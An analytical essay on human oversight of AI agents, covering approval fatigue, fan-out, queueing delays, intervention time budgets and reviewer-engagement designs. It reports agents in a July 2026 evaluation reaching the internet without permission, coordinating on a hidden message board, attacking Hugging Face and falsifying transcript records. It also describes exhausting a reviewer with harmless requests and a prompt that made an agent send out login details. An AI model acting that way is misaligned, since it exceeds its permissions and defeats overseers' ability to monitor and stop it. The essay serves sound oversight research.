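Long before auto mode became the default, many users had stopped approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted more. People with around ten sessions interrupted about 5% of turns, and the most experienced users interrupted about 9%. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

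Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change of strategy. Beginners who approve each step can reject a bad one before it runs, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong, perhaps with a better instinct for when that is necessary. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which supports this interpretation.

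The same data also fit a user who checks less. In 17% of interruptions the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and other users stopped it because they had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves. Users can interrupt for any of these reasons without paying close attention to the agent's work. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. Most turns may need no correction, so this figure doesn't prove neglect, but it is compatible with a lot of it.

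The rise from 5% to 9% of turns could also occur without any change in how closely people watch. If experienced users' turns last nearly twice as long, those users will interrupt nearly twice the share of turns at the same rate per minute. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The study covers only people who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before its publication in February averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from other users at the start.

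The two trends also don't establish that the same people both approve everything and interrupt often. Some experienced users may approve everything and rarely look, while others keep the approval prompts and interrupt often. To separate the explanations, Anthropic would have to measure how many real failures each group catches, which the study didn't do.

In an experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing an agent ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. They were about equally confident on every task, even though their detection of defects varied substantially. If activity and confidence don't show whether someone is supervising effectively, the number of interruptions probably doesn't either.

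Human involvement also seems to fall as tasks get more complex. Among requests from customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, the February study found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. These are upper estimates, because the model that classified the requests sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none. Anthropic suggests that involvement falls because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

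Anthropic later became more cautious about relying on users to watch agents and interrupt them. It calls this safeguard fallible because users must be technical and attentive enough to notice when an agent goes off course, and it considers the safeguard much less likely to work for people who run several agents at once.

### Why more approvals can make a system less safe

If each prompt uses up some of the reviewer's attention, a company can't make an agent safer simply by asking more often. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns this idea into a model. Software gives each action a risk score, sends those above a threshold to a reviewer and lets the rest run. The reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first *C* reviews, which is her capacity, and then gets worse. After ℓ reviews, the chance that she catches a dangerous action is:

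r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

An operator with a capacity of 25 reviews catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

A dangerous action can get through because the software lets it run without review or because a tired reviewer approves it. Sending the reviewer more actions makes the first less likely but the second more likely, so the safest arrangement is to send her some actions but not all. Turan ran the model on 125 actions and varied the capacity.

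| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send her | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by sending many harmless requests before a malicious action. In a simulation with a capacity of 25, when the software sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless requests. Sending her only 26% of routine actions kept her from tiring, and the attack did not succeed until the attacker had added about 100 harmless requests.

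Turan states that this is a simulation, not a human study. A formula makes the simulated reviewer's performance decline, with no recovery after a break. Turan labeled two-thirds of the 125 actions dangerous, whereas nearly all actions in real work are harmless. The model can show that more approvals might reduce safety, but not at what point this happens with real people.

Anthropic's measurements allow a rough check with less generous assumptions. Suppose the billing agent takes 500 actions in a session, one of them dangerous, and the developer catches 17% of dangerous actions in her first 50 prompts and 5% after that. If she reviews all 500, she has about a 6% chance of catching the dangerous one. If she reviews only the actions that the classifier's fast filter selects, she gets about 43 prompts and her chance rises to 16%, even though the filter sometimes misses the dangerous action.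 But the full classifier would have an 83% chance of blocking the action without her.

The sudden drop after 50 prompts is an assumption, and the one small experiment on the question does not support it. In another of Yan's conditions, a model approved eight of the 18 actions and left ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. These participants averaged 12 seconds per prompt instead of eight, perhaps because the model had taken the easy decisions. But they blocked 53.9% of the actions that went too far, slightly less than the 59.6% among people who decided on all 18 actions themselves. Eighteen prompts in under three minutes probably tire nobody, however, so this is a weak test of what happens after 50 or 300.

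### Whether automated review should replace human approval

Anthropic has largely made this choice for its users. On 14 August 2026, it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans. On 22 October, it announced that it would extend the default the following week to most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. By 12 November, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Users and administrators can still choose another mode.

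Besides the tester study, the company cites real sessions from May and June that its safety software had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the software flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the percentage there would fall even if auto mode had prevented no harmful actions.

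The main argument for replacing routine approval is that the testers caught few dangerous commands that the classifier missed. They caught six, or one for every 175 dangerous commands. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous, a company would need about 1.75 million approvals for each extra catch. At five seconds each, those approvals would take about 2,400 hours and cost roughly $146,000 at $60 an hour. The true cost could be several times higher or lower because the estimate is based on only six catches, but few companies would knowingly pay that much to review ordinary commands.

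The result changes when the company requires approval only for a dangerous kind of action. If one in 100 deletions in the live customer database is harmful, each extra catch costs about $1,500 by the same calculation, which is cheap compared with losing the database. A reviewer who gets a handful of these requests a week should also catch a larger share of the harmful ones than someone on her sixtieth prompt of the day.

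This helps to reconcile the tester study with Anthropic's advice. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of high-stakes infrastructure, and arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully approved every action. In August, it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, in the same post that reported how poorly people review. The testers' results describe people clicking through a stream of prompts. They are little evidence of how well an engineer would do who knows the database, expects trouble and has ten minutes to look. The advice is sensible, but Anthropic has not published a catch rate for such engineers.

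Unlike the classifier, the user also knows what she meant by her request. The classifier's typical mistake is to treat an ambiguous request as consent. A company that keeps some human approvals should therefore keep them for actions where the user's intention is unclear or the harm would be severe.

Letting users decide which actions need approval may not achieve this. In Yan's third condition, participants wrote their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an action that went too far, they approved it two-thirds of the time. They blocked fewer of these actions than people who had to review every action, yet felt just as much in control. Choosing "ask me" postpones the decision to a moment when the user may be inclined to say yes.

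Companies can also reduce the number of approvals by limiting what the agent can do. A sandbox, which confines a program to certain files and network connections, cut permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. It also protects against harmful requests that look legitimate to every reviewer. In a security exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that told it to send login details to an outside address. Claude Code sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that a classifier that checks actions against the user's wishes had no mismatch to detect, because the instruction came from the user, and that only limits on file and network access would have worked.

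Such limits don't prevent mistakes in work that the agent must be allowed to do. The billing agent needs permission to edit the discount rules, so a sandbox that keeps it out of the customer database will still let it change every customer's price.

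## How many systems one person can follow, and how fast they can step in

An operator who no longer has to approve every command can run several agents at once. In *Running auto mode in production*, a post on Anthropic's product site, Vorwerck (2026) quotes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who usually has three or four Claude Code sessions open and checks in when he needs to. According to the post, Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

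The number of agents the billing developer can add depends on how often she has to attend to each one and for how long. Each agent she adds also affects how quickly she can step in when one goes wrong.

### Fan-out

Robotics researchers worked on this problem two decades ago. In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work without attention. One of their measures of how much attention a robot demands was fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate at once. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), calculated this number by dividing the time a robot stays active by the time the person spends on each interaction. If the robot also stays active during the interaction, the result is:

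fan-out = (time alone ÷ time per check) + 1

Suppose a developer is monitoring coding agents that can each work alone for 20 minutes, and each check takes her four minutes. After checking one agent, she has 20 minutes before she has to check it again. That is enough time to check five others, so she can follow six in total.

That assumes she remembers what each agent was doing. If she needs two extra minutes to recall the task and find her place, each check takes six minutes. The formula then gives 20 ÷ 6 + 1, or about 4.3, so she can follow only four agents.

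Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, developed a secondary-task method for measuring how much neglect a robot tolerates. They used the results to estimate the largest robot team one person can manage and to predict how well it would perform, under certain assumptions of independence. Coding agents can easily break such assumptions. If one agent changes how the billing code rounds prices while another writes tests for the old rounding, the developer can't judge either piece of work on its own.

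Neglect time is also harder to determine for an AI agent. The interval between its requests shows how long it runs without asking for help, but not how long it can run before it makes a serious mistake. If an agent starts asking for help every 180 minutes instead of every 20, the formula's estimate of how many agents the developer can follow rises to 46, even though her ability to understand them hasn't changed.

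The longer an agent works, the more there is to check. If 20 minutes of work take four minutes to check, then at the same rate three hours take 36 minutes, and fan-out is still six. Fan-out rises only if checking time grows more slowly than working time, which can happen when a measurement replaces part of the checking. Vorwerck describes a Nuro agent that ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three proposed code changes. Nuro uses such long runs for tasks with a clear score, so the engineer can start with the score instead of reconstructing seven hours of work.

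The number of agents people choose to run doesn't measure how many they can supervise well. *ParallelPilot* (2026), a user study of people supervising several coding agents, recorded the largest number that participants ran at once and the number they felt comfortable supervising, but neither number measures what share of the agents' errors participants caught.

### Why the formula is optimistic

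A developer who follows six agents under the original assumptions has no spare time, because six four-minute checks fill the whole 24-minute cycle. This works only if the agents need checks one after another, on schedule. If two need a check at the same time, one has to wait, and the developer has no time to catch up.

The simplest queueing model assumes that requests arrive at random, that the length of each check varies randomly around an average, and that one person handles the requests in order. Load is the share of her time that the checks take up, and:

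average time from request to completed check = checking time ÷ (1 − load)

A four-minute check therefore takes an average of eight minutes at 50% load and 40 minutes at 90%, including the wait. At 90% load, the developer has only six free minutes an hour, so a few requests arriving close together can cause long delays for the ones behind them. One request in 20 takes two hours or more at that load.

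The delay depends heavily on whether the agents stop while they wait. When the operator is in the loop, an agent stops until she answers, but when she is on the loop, it keeps working and may raise another problem before she has dealt with the last one. The table assumes that each agent needs a four-minute check after an average of 20 minutes' work.

| Number of agents | Average time to a completed check if agents keep working | Average time to a completed check if agents stop and wait |
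|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 3 | 10 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 4 | 20 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 5 | Grows without limit | 8 minutes |
| 6 | Grows without limit | 10 minutes |

Having agents stop and wait for the operator keeps the queue short, but with six agents, each is idle for about a third of the day. A company that wants to avoid this idle time may let the agents keep working while they wait, but the operator then can't manage all six.

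*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates a software team whose agents ask for help at random times. Any requests that people can't resolve in one sprint, a fixed period of work, are added to a backlog for the next. The model assumes that the number of requests rises with the work the agents complete and with technical debt, the accumulated shortcuts that make code harder to change. These assumptions are plausible, and they imply that faster agents don't relieve an overloaded operator. If agents raise 44 requests per sprint and people can resolve 40, the backlog after ten sprints is a full sprint's work.

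A company can shorten the wait for urgent requests by moving them to the front of the queue. At 90% load, a rare urgent request then takes about eight minutes on average instead of 40, because it waits only for the check in progress. This helps only if the software recognises which requests are urgent. Two operators can also share one queue, which cuts the average time per request from 40 minutes to 21 when both are at 90% load, provided that each can check any agent's work without extra time to understand it.

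### The intervention time budget

Waiting in the queue is only part of the delay before an operator can prevent harm. Someone or something has to detect the problem, the alert has to reach the right person, and that person has to regain awareness of what the agent is doing, decide what to do and carry it out. Intervention works only if:

detecting + routing + regaining awareness + deciding + acting < time until the harm is irreversible

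Suppose the billing agent puts a wrong discount rule into use 30 minutes before the company sends its invoices. The times below are invented.

| Step | What happens | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | The monitor examines the change after the agent finishes its turn | 15 |
| Routing | The alert waits until the developer opens it | 10 |
| Regaining awareness | She finds out which rule changed and why | 8 |
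| Deciding | She concludes that the rule is wrong and that the invoices must not go out | 5 |
| Acting | She cancels the billing run | 2 |
| Total | | 40 |

She is ten minutes too late. Halving the time she needs to regain awareness would save only four minutes, while detection and routing take 25 of the 40. Training her to read faster would therefore help less than running the monitor more often. If the agent deletes a customer table in five seconds, no realistic improvement to any step will let her stop it, so the company has to prevent the deletion or be able to restore the table.

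*SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, applies this reasoning to requests for human approval. It compares the average wait for an operator with the action's reversibility window, the time within which someone can undo the action without the cost growing. If the wait is longer than the window, the operator's oversight is only nominal. Under the framework, a company must therefore set the rule for which actions need approval and the number of available operators together.

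Checking whether the average wait fits within the window for stepping in is a useful test, but it is too lenient. In the simplest queue, at high loads, about a third of requests miss the window when the average wait equals it. The wait also leaves out the time the operator needs to understand the request and act on it.

### Takeover times in automated driving

Researchers have measured takeovers most thoroughly in cars that drive themselves until they signal the driver to take control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of just under three seconds. Averages in individual experiments ranged from less than a second to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or looking at another task, and responded faster in urgent situations or if they had already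 practised a takeover in the experiment.

People vary widely in how long they take to resume control when there is no urgency. In Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), 26 people took over from an automated car in a simulator under these conditions, and their times ranged from about two to 26 seconds. A system that allows only the average time would give many drivers too little.

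These driver response times are only an analogy for supervising AI agents. Most of the experiments started timing at an alarm, so they left out the time needed to detect a problem and alert the right person. They stopped timing when the driver steered, braked or took the wheel, which can happen before she understands the situation. A driver also sees the road as soon as she looks up and has practised the response for years, while a developer who opens an alert may have to read several files before she knows whether anything is wrong.

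Three seconds is therefore closer to the time someone needs to press a stop button after an unmistakable alarm than to the time they need to judge a code change. The relative findings apply better to monitoring AI agents than the exact times do. An operator absorbed in another agent's work will probably respond more slowly, and one who has practised stopping an agent will probably respond faster.

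### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how long the steps can take. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards switched off. Its agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not identify them as the likely source until 20 July. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes several signals that could have led people to the problem sooner.

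| Date | Signal | Who saw it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | An internal team | The leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the research network | On-call responders, who traced it to an evaluation and the message board | They advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
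| 5 July | An alert after the agents' heavy use had knocked out a shared software service | Incident responders, who found signs of unauthorised administrator access | They took the service offline and rebuilt it, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face's public announcement of a break-in | OpenAI staff, by the next day | They asked, as a customer, whether it had affected OpenAI's data |
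| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | OpenAI's responders | They began stopping evaluation runs five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI | OpenAI's responders | They contacted Hugging Face, and the companies matched their evidence |

On 27 June, detection and routing worked, but decision-making failed. Because the evaluation was supposed to make agents attack software, suspicious activity may have seemed less alarming than it does in hindsight. On 5 July, the responders repaired the service without understanding how the agents had been using it. The rebuild happened to erase the message board, and the agents set up a new one on 8 July. More alerts would not necessarily have fixed either problem.

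OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but used "should" instead of "could" in its summary, published the same day.

Once the agents could run commands on one part of Hugging Face's systems, they took less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access to several groups of its servers. Identifying the agents one day after the attack began, instead of nine, would still have been too late to prevent this access.

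The response on Sunday 19 July was faster but also came too late. The alert arrived at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43, agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, including some belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37. To protect those secrets, they would have had to understand the alert and stop the agents within two hours and 40 minutes.

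Shutting everything down took much longer than the first stop. OpenAI had blocked all new launches of the evaluation by 20 July, and staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving that family of models. They later found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI is now building tools that let responders halt evaluations by type of agent or task, which should make shutdowns faster.

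METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, about 1,200 of which used the main message board. Between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, they sent more than 70,000 messages and files, an average of about nine a minute. About 700 agents took part in the attack. At ten seconds per item, one person would need almost five 40-hour weeks to read all the messages and files.

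Working out what had happened was slow even afterwards, with plenty of help. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of access to AI models. They still had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they described as often unreliable. They found that agents had falsified some of the recorded actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, though only in small tests, but OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records, but an investigator who has to verify the log first needs more time.

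Hugging Face used AI to shorten the same step. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI agents helped reconstruct the timeline of the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. The commercial models it first tried blocked the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to a model it could run on its own machines, and advises others to have one ready before an incident. After the attack, which took place over a weekend, it also changed its alerts so that a severe one pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

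METR did not examine OpenAI's own investigation, so the account of who knew what and when comes mainly from OpenAI. The incident also happened in a test, so it doesn't show how quickly the company would react to a deployed agent.

### Oversight saturation

Oversight saturation is the point at which people are so busy supervising their current agents that they can't effectively monitor any more. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways multi-agent systems fail.

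Fan-out can overestimate how many agents it takes to reach that point, because it counts agents but not the interactions between them. Six agents form 15 pairs in which one agent could affect the other's work, and 1,200 agents form more than 700,000. Most pairs never interact, but an operator doesn't know in advance which ones will.

The July incident shows why reading one agent's log at a time may not be enough. On the message board, an agent that METR calls PHASEONE[big] assigned tasks to hundreds of others, which often passed parts of those tasks on. When METR sampled 30 agents at random, nine had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. Someone reading one of those nine logs might see an odd request and miss the larger project. An operator would have seen much more by watching the message board, but would have had to know it existed.

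Giving each operator fewer agents would reduce the load, but one operator's agents can still affect another's. Two developers may each follow three agents easily while nobody watches what passes between the two groups. If the agents share files or messages, someone has to be responsible for those exchanges too.

Stepping in is even harder when the agents belong to different organisations. Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems that one organisation governs alone, systems in which several organisations share rules, and open environments with no central authority. One organisation can act on every agent by itself only in the first kind. Hugging Face could cut the attacking agents off from its systems but could not switch them off. The time needed to end the threat at its source therefore included the time OpenAI needed to recognise its own agents.

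### Pausing, delaying and reversing actions

If an operator can't step in fast enough, the company can give them more time by pausing the agent when an alert appears, delaying actions before they take effect, or making actions easier to reverse. In the billing example, the five steps took 40 minutes, but the invoices went out after 30.

| Arrangement | What must happen before the deadline | Time needed | Time available |
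|---|---|---|---|
| Original arrangement | All five steps | 40 minutes | 30 minutes |
| The alert automatically pauses the agent and the billing run | Detecting | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Every change waits an hour before it takes effect | All five steps | 40 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Invoices stay in an outbox for four hours | All five steps | 40 minutes | 270 minutes |

An automatic pause helps most because the operator no longer has to finish all four steps before more harm occurs. She can take an hour to understand the change. However, the pause also has to stop anything the agent has already started. If it stops the agent but not the scheduled billing run, the wrong invoices still go out.

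A pause also cannot prevent harm that occurs before detection. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts might have changed the decision on 27 June, but it could not have prevented harm before anyone received an alert.

Delays give the operator time to step in even if the monitor raises no alarm, because a colleague or a customer may notice the problem first. But they also hold up every harmless change. An hour's delay may be acceptable for a new discount rule and unacceptable for an urgent repair to a payment system. A company can reduce this waiting by delaying only actions that are hard to undo.

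Reversing an action helps only while doing so can still remove the harm. The company can restore a deleted table from a backup or withdraw an unsent invoice, but replacing a stolen password doesn't undo the exposure of customer data that someone has already read. Other work may also depend on the mistake by the time it is reversed. If three agents rely on the wrong discount rule during the afternoon, undoing it in the evening means undoing or checking their work too.

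When no operator can respond within the reversibility window, SARC requires the system to treat the action as denied by default. This is the opposite of a timed veto, under which an action goes ahead unless the operator objects. The company can also add operators, send them fewer kinds of request, or block the action.

Denying requests by default when no operator answers prevents unreviewed actions, but it can also cause harm. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records may leave some of them in neither the old database nor the new one. If a payment service is failing, refusing the repair prolongs the outage. The company has to decide beforehand where each kind of task can safely stop, because an operator with 40 minutes of work and 30 minutes to do it has no time to work that out.

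## Ways of giving operators active work

A pause gives an operator time to think, but she may still approve a change she would have approved without it. Other designs give her a specific task, such as committing to an answer first or doing the job by hand for a while. Researchers have tested some of these designs with people, while others exist only as proposals or product features.

| Design | What the operator does | Failure it addresses | Tested with people? |
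|---|---|---|---|
| Prior commitment | Records her own answer before she sees the system's | Anchoring and automation bias | Yes, with AI advice |
| Forced questions and delays | Answers a question or waits before she accepts | Approval by reflex | Yes, with AI advice and AI-written plans |
| Plan review | Corrects the agent's plan before the work starts | Misunderstood instructions | Partly |
| Batch review | Judges a finished unit of work as a whole | Approval fatigue | Only indirectly |
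| Temporary manual control | Does the automated task herself for a while | Complacency, and perhaps skill loss | Yes, in a flight simulation |
| Displays and linked summaries | Compares the agent's account with the goal and the evidence | Poor situation awareness | Yes, in small studies of agents |
| Graduated oversight | Decides only on the riskier actions | Approval fatigue | Partly |

Even a "yes" in this table is weak evidence about daily work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* describes most research on the subject as either controlled studies of artificial checking tasks or conceptual argument.

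### Deciding first, or having to wait

Before the developer opens the billing agent's summary, she could write down which files the change should touch and what a sample invoice should add up to. If the agent's result differs, she has a reason to look more closely. This practice, called prior commitment, is meant to keep the agent's answer from shaping hers.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this design and two others with 199 people online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and got the ingredient wrong on a quarter of the questions.

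In the ordinary designs, participants immediately saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation. One of the three forcing designs made them answer before seeing the suggestion and then let them revise. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third made them click a button to see it. A separate group worked without AI.

| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
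|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think recovered less than half of the accuracy they lost when given a wrong suggestion. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer works better than waiting for one.

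Forced thinking also had little effect on the overall score. A gain of 19 percentage points on a quarter of the questions should have raised the score by about five points, but it rose by only one. This suggests that participants lost some accuracy when the AI was right, perhaps by overruling good suggestions. With an agent that is right 99 times out of 100, even a slight tendency to overrule it could outweigh the benefit of the extra catches. Forced thinking makes most sense where a missed failure does far more harm than a rejected good change.

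Buçinca and colleagues also report that participants liked the more effective designs less, but the evidence is mixed. Lower trust and liking were associated with better performance when the AI was wrong, but people who notice a system's mistakes have good reason to trust it less. On average, participants liked the forcing designs slightly less than the ordinary ones (3.6 against 3.8 out of 5), but the difference was not statistically significant. They did find the forcing designs significantly more complex.

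When the AI was wrong and participants had to get both the ingredient and the substitute right, only those who enjoy effortful thinking improved significantly. Forced thinking may therefore help a company's most careful reviewers more than the ones who click fastest.

Committing to an answer takes seconds for a question about a meal, but for a task that takes an agent three hours, it could mean doing the whole job. The developer can record only an expectation, such as an invoice total, and that won't expose a failure she didn't anticipate. Mitchell and colleagues propose prior commitment for people who oversee agents and add that it leaves a record for later audits, but they don't test it.

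### Questions about the plan

A question can direct attention to a particular weakness. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the five plans contained an error, which the draft repeated. One group had to identify assumptions behind the plan before giving a final verdict. Another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth got no such questions.

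People who examined assumptions accepted faulty work significantly less often than people who answered the what-if question. But neither group differed significantly from people who were asked no question, which is the comparison a company needs when deciding whether to use either one.

In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group had less than half the odds of judging the work correctly, compared with the group that got no questions. The four groups rank in exactly the opposite order in the two analyses, and the effect of a planted error is also reversed. One analysis may have swapped the codes for right and wrong answers. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the experiment can't support Ghosh and colleagues' conclusion that the assumptions question reduced overreliance the most.

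Participants rated the two questions together as significantly more helpful than either alone, but the combination did not significantly improve their judgements.

The interviews that accompanied the experiment show how such a question could work. One participant had skimmed a draft and didn't know where to start checking it. When asked about assumptions, the participant returned to the plan and noticed that the AI was relying on information nobody had given it.

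Mitchell and colleagues propose similar questions, such as which assumption an approval rests on, for high-stakes moments in an agent's work. Limiting the questions to those moments seems wise, because operators who saw one 50 times a day would probably start clicking through it without thinking.

### Reviewing the plan before and the batch after

Reviewing a plan lets the operator correct a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans. But people don't always read a plan first, even when it is on the screen. Of the 12 people Ghosh and colleagues interviewed, five concentrated on the draft and three used the plan only for reference.

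A plan also can't cover choices that arise later. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company supervised Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent, on three tasks at once. They could edit its plans before it started. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium.

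Ten of the 12 completed attempts at that task ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants in those attempts noticed, and none of the three reached the correct answer. A plan approved beforehand probably wouldn't have included the estimate, because the agent made it only after failing to find the price.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), an analysis of user-reported failures, proposes that the interface show how the agent has interpreted the task before it starts. The operator would then oversee changes to the terms of the delegation instead of approving single actions. For example, if the developer told the billing agent to fix the rounding and keep all tests running, the agent would have to consult her before switching off a test, because that would change the terms.

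In batch review, the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then presents all its changes together. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this because the operator can judge related actions side by side and is interrupted less often. For example, a developer would see new rounding code next to a disabled test. Because batching delays review, it suits work that stays in a draft or a test environment until the operator has finished reviewing it.

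The closest evidence comes from people who checked an agent's finished code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants readily recognised faulty code when a check visibly failed, but often missed defects that passed the available checks. In interviews before that experiment, one regular AI user said that a made-up article "snapped me out of it", and another said they didn't look through an agent's work much unless something was broken.

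Each batch of an agent's work should probably come with automated checks whose failures the operator can see. For example, when an agent changes billing code, software could list every disabled test and recalculate ten sample invoices. If the checks found a discrepancy, the developer could start there instead of with a page of plausible code. Code with a defect that no check covers would still look fine.

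### Taking the task back for a while

If people stop checking because automation always does the task, the designer can occasionally return the task to them. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in a flight simulation similar to those in the complacency experiments (*Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, 1996).

The experiment lasted three 30-minute sessions, with automation again monitoring the gauges. In one group, everyone took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only participants who had monitored poorly took over. The control groups left the gauges to the automation throughout.

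All groups detected few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then took over manually for ten minutes detected significantly more afterward. Ten minutes is too short to rebuild a lost skill, so the benefit probably came from renewed attention or a fresh sense of how the gauges behave. The experiment ended 40 minutes later, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

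The developer could fix every tenth billing bug herself. If the company has 40 such bugs a month and each takes her two hours, this would take her one working day a month. She should take over whole tasks, because to continue half-finished work she would first have to work out what the agent had done.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend regular unaided work to preserve skill. The colonoscopy study gives some reason to doubt that this works, because the Polish doctors still worked without AI on some days. If AI caused the fall in their detection rate, those days were not enough to prevent it.

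### Why explanations can raise trust without exposing errors

People who read an AI's explanation can check each claim, or they can take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. Checking takes effort, and Buçinca and colleagues argue that people seldom do it for each suggestion. They cite earlier studies in which explanations increased trust without helping people detect wrong recommendations. Their experiment can't isolate the effect of explanations, because every version of the AI included one.

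Another weakness of an agent's explanation is that a sensible procedure can still produce a wrong answer. The agent may visit the right website and open the right page but read the wrong row of a price table. Participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues often justified accepting wrong answers by pointing to the agent's reasonable process. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves.

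The researchers then had 12 people judge finished tasks using three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's steps in order. A citation summary linked statements to screenshots. A specification listed the task's requirements, whether the agent had met them, and the agent's assumptions.

| Summary | Judged correctly when the answer was wrong | Judged correctly when the answer was right | Average time per task |
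|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The summary that focused most on process was the worst at exposing errors. However, the gap between 39% and 65% is only six judgements out of 23, and each summary came with different tasks, so some of the gap may be due to easier tasks.

In a final study with 12 participants, the researchers tested a new interface based on what they had learned. People found errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their overall accuracy barely changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident than people using the old interface that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. Twelve people are too few to establish the size of these effects, but the combination is worrying. A company that measured only reviewing time and confidence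 would have considered the new interface a success.

Explanations are most likely to help when checking them takes less effort than redoing the task. An invoice total listed with its three components meets this condition, but an essay about why a refactoring is safe does not. Explanations should also state what the agent assumed and what it failed to find, since an account of completed steps can leave out both. One participant preferred the specification for this reason and felt the other summaries conveyed confidence with little basis.

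The reader also needs enough knowledge to judge the explanation and a reason to make the effort. The forcing designs provide some of that reason, since they improved people's judgement without changing the explanations. No experiment described here tests all these conditions together, so they are a reasonable guide to design but not an established rule.

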